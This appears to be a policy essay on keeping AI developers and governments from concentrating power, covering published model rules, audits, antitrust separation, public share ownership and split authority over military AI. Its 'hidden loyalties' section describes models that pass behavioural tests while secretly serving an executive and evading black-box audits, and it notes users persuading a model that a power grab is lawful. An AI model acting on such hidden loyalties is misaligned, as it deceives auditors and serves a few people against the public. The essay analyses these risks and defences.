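Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes close to part of what Cotra wants. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution's next sentence: "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." Anthropic also tells Claude not to pursue hidden agendas. It wants Claude to avoid causing the company legal or reputational harm, but otherwise not to favour the company's interests when helping users.

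OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, followed by instructions from businesses that build on its models, and then users' requests. Businesses and users can't override the hard rules, which include limits on breaking the law. OpenAI deliberately doesn't train its models to decide what is good for humanity, because the company would then be settling moral questions for everyone. It has also promised never to use its background instructions to ChatGPT to intentionally make the chatbot less objective.

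Claude has to judge what counts as illegitimate, so a clever user might persuade it that a power grab is lawful. OpenAI's models follow a chain of command and need less of that judgement, but this offers little protection if the person abusing the chain of command runs OpenAI.

Outsiders can read both sets of rules and test whether the public models follow them. OpenAI has released test scenarios for this purpose and admits that its models don't yet fully comply, partly because training can't cover every situation. Outsiders can't run the same tests on a model that a company uses only internally or has adapted for an army, although a military model would matter most in a coup. When Anthropic published its constitution, it said that some of its specialised models didn't fully fit the document.

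Companies can also rewrite their own rules. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic doesn't say who has to approve changes to the constitution, though he thinks it is too early to make it hard to amend. A Lawfare article leaves open whether outsiders will ever have any authority over the document. Another warns that talk of Claude's good character distracts from the power of the company that builds and configures it.

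Forethought would put some of the rules into government contracts, which neither side can change alone. But a government can still threaten a company that won't agree to a change, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### Looking for hidden loyalties

A model could follow every published rule in tests and still secretly serve the chief executive. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that tests of a model's responses mostly missed such loyalties, while checks of the training data found them.

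Auditors therefore need access to more than the finished model. Forethought proposes letting them examine its internal workings, the training data, the code and the code's change history. More outside audits might help less than they seem to, because teams using the same tests would probably all miss the same thing. If each of three audits had a 30% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 66% if the audits were independent.

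The September pact's promise of outside evaluators is voluntary, and even an evaluator with good access may be unable to publish its findings. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, was heavily redacted.

A company could also pass an audit and then change the model. Forethought suggests taking a fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from all its parameters that changes if any of them changes. If several bodies kept the fingerprint, an army could check that it had received the model the auditors approved. This wouldn't help if the auditors had missed a hidden loyalty, and every update would need a new audit.

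Forethought would also divide the work of building a model. One team would write the rules, a second would turn them into training data, and a third would run the training, so that no executive could secretly control every stage. It wants human teams to keep these jobs even after AI can do them.

An AI could alert outsiders when someone asked it to help with a coup, but false alarms would be a serious problem. A model that handled a billion requests a day and wrongly flagged one in a million would send 1,000 false reports daily. The people who received them would learn a lot about others' private conversations.

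Employees may notice problems that neither auditors nor AI report. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers. It also requires the largest developers to let staff report them anonymously inside the company. But the law defines catastrophe mainly by deaths and financial damage, so an engineer who discovered a hidden loyalty before it had done any harm might not be protected. Whistleblowing also becomes less useful as AI takes over research, because fewer people see anything worth reporting.

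Audits would give officials power over companies if officials chose the auditors. A president could use a hostile audit to exclude a critic from government work, or appoint auditors who would overlook a loyalty to the president.

### Breaking up companies and opening up markets

One way to help new AI developers is to stop companies that rent out computing power from owning all or part of an AI developer. Microsoft would have to sell its stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic. Google would also have to part with either DeepMind or its cloud business. A newcomer could then rent chips from a supplier with no reason to favour a rival.

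Congress tried a similar separation with the railways. In 1906 it barred them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could squeeze out other mines. Three years later, the Supreme Court held that a railway could still carry the coal of a company whose shares it owned. A law separating cloud companies from AI developers would therefore have to cover partial ownership as well.

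Separation could also leave developers short of money. In 2024 the US Justice Department proposed that Google sell its AI investments as part of the remedy for its search monopoly. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise capital, and the department dropped the proposal in March 2025.

Competition authorities and courts took several other steps in 2025:

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
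|---|---|---|
| January | US Federal Trade Commission | Its staff warned that cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic could make switching harder and reveal sensitive information |
| March | UK Competition and Markets Authority | Closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI because the partnership did not count as a merger |
| July | A panel of the same UK authority | Recommended investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's power in cloud computing |
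| September | US federal court | Barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini assistant and ordered it to share some search data with rivals |
| November | European Commission | Began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face its strictest rules for digital markets |
| December | European Commission | Opened an investigation into whether Meta was unfairly keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp |

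None of these steps separated a cloud company from a developer. The British decision on Microsoft shows the limits of merger control, which mainly covers takeovers. A cloud company can get much of what it wants without one, through a large investment and a supply contract.

Merger control would matter more after a crash, when the largest remaining companies might try to buy failing developers. Authorities sometimes allow such a purchase because the developer would otherwise close, but they could first require it to look for a buyer outside the leading group, even one that offered less.

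Interoperability rules, which require companies' products to work together, would make customers less dependent on any one supplier. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, makes cloud companies remove obstacles to switching and phases out the fees they charge customers who leave. A similar rule for AI might let a tax office move its files, instructions and records to another model. Interoperability is probably the safest competition measure, because it weakens a supplier without requiring officials to choose a winner. But it would do little about a company whose AI was far better than everyone else's, and some customers might switch to Chinese suppliers.

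Forethought would encourage separate companies to adapt and resell models, and discourage developers from designing their own chips. Discouraging in-house chips could increase Nvidia's power, because developers that design their own depend less on Nvidia.

### Public ownership

Politicians who usually disagree have proposed that the public own part of AI companies. On 5 June 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Nearly two weeks later, the White House still had not said how large the stakes would be or how it would use them (Fortune, 2026).

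OpenAI voluntarily offered to donate shares to a fund for the public, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which also reported that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for over a year. The offer was reportedly 5% of the company, and other developers were expected to give a similar share. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware.

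Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June. Its summary describes a one-time tax of 50% of the shares of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Sanders values the resulting fund at $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 per American if all of it goes to direct payments. The 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, and the same payout rate would give each American about $6 a year.

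Neither proposal has led to a law or an announced deal. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors in June, and Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### A share of the profits or a vote?

Owning shares can bring money, votes or both. Anthropic's trust elects most of the company's directors but has no claim on its profits. The US government received a "golden share" in US Steel in 2025 that lets the president veto decisions such as closing plants but pays no dividends. Non-voting shares can bring money but no votes, so a fund that held only those could make the public richer without restraining those who control the companies.

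Payments alone would do little to protect people's political power as AI takes over their work. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, but since 2016 its politicians have regularly paid less than the original formula would give. An AI dividend would be just as easy to cut if the government no longer needed its people.

Sanders wants votes as well as money, so a seven-member commission would use the fund's shares to block decisions it considered harmful. If a founder held 60% of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, and the fund took half of every class of share with full voting rights, the founder would be left with 30%, other shareholders with 20% and the commission with 50%. The commission could then block a decision that needs a majority, but it would need other shareholders' support to pass one.

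In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public stakes as a way to give people a say in how a few companies change their lives. But they complain that there was little public debate before the Trump administration took 10% of the chipmaker Intel. The government announced 30 such investments, worth $26.7 billion, in about a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. When officials negotiate a stake in private, they gain influence that the public may not share.

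Sanders's bill might also reduce the number of developers. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that the tax would probably reach well beyond the leading firms. In the simple model of entry, each of N firms earns S/N² towards a fixed cost F, where S is the market's total sales. If investors expected to lose half of those earnings, firms would enter only until N = √(S/2F). With sales of 100 and a fixed cost of 4, the market would support three firms instead of five.

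The bill would also make large companies separate their AI and non-AI businesses within 90 days, whereas AT&T had almost two years for its break-up in the 1980s. The bill's definition of AI includes both data centres and AI services, so it might leave a cloud company and its AI developer together. But Google's AI business would lose the advertising profits that help it compete.

### When the government profits too

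A government that owned much of the AI industry would have a financial reason to protect it. If a safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and its yearly payments would fall by about $100 per person, so voters might oppose the rule too. The government would also have less reason to promote competition, because a monopolist's high prices would bring in public money. Zuckerman warns in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that such a fund might shield AI companies from regulation and competition.

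Governments already have an interest in companies' success because they tax profits. In the US, the 21% federal tax works somewhat like a non-voting stake of the same size in every company. But the tax applies to nearly every industry, so the Treasury gains less from favouring AI companies over the businesses they replace.

Norway avoids some of this conflict of interest by investing its oil money in thousands of companies around the world. An AI fund could do the same by gradually selling its AI shares and buying others. It would then have less reason to protect AI companies, but it would also give up the votes it would need to control them.

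Shares can also become part of a bargain. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that OpenAI was offering a stake while the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. The talks had begun long before that dispute, so the offer probably didn't start as payment for a release. Still, a company shouldn't negotiate a gift to the people deciding whether it may sell its product.

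A government that owns shares in a company might also rescue it if it starts to fail. Sebastian Mallaby, a host of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, doubts that OpenAI's finances are strong. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, though Congress could find the money elsewhere.

### How to avoid giving officials too much power

Many of these measures would give officials new ways to reward or punish companies. They could choose the auditors, delay a merger, withhold computing time or use the public's votes to replace a chief executive. Officials have already used laws this way. In 2026 they used an anti-sabotage law and export rules against one AI developer. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch thought that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Under nationalisation, the president's staff might decide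 whom the AI should obey.

Splitting authority makes this kind of abuse harder. Forethought would require several senior officials to approve important orders to military AI, and might let judges veto them. Nobody would command enough military AI to stage a coup. The army would buy from several suppliers that don't all rely on the same developer's AI. Companies would also report to legislators from every major party, so that the president's allies couldn't keep the information to themselves.

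Requiring more people to agree has a cost, because any of them may block a legitimate order. Suppose each official has a 20% chance of approving an abuse and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate order:

| Who must agree | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a legitimate order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 10% |
| Two out of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

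A two-thirds rule improves on a single official in both respects. Requiring all three officials to agree protects much better against abuse, but might be too slow or obstructive for a war. The figures assume that the officials decide independently. If one president could appoint and dismiss all three, they might all give the same answer. In that case, an abuse would go ahead about 20% of the time under any of the rules.

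Sanders's commission has some of this independence. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four of the seven seats. But four seats are a majority, so one party could still control the commission. A president might also try to dismiss members who resisted, as Trump did with the Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission.

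Officials who don't answer to the president provide a stronger check. The attorneys general of California and Delaware helped keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control in 2025, and neither owed their job to the White House or the company. A court or an allied government could provide similar oversight of military AI.

A determined leader could still try to remove these safeguards, but Forethought expects them to help because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and because removing a safeguard would alert others who stood to lose. It also argues that even powerful people have reason to support such limits while they don't know who will be in a position to seize power. That reason weakens once a company or a party expects to be in that position.
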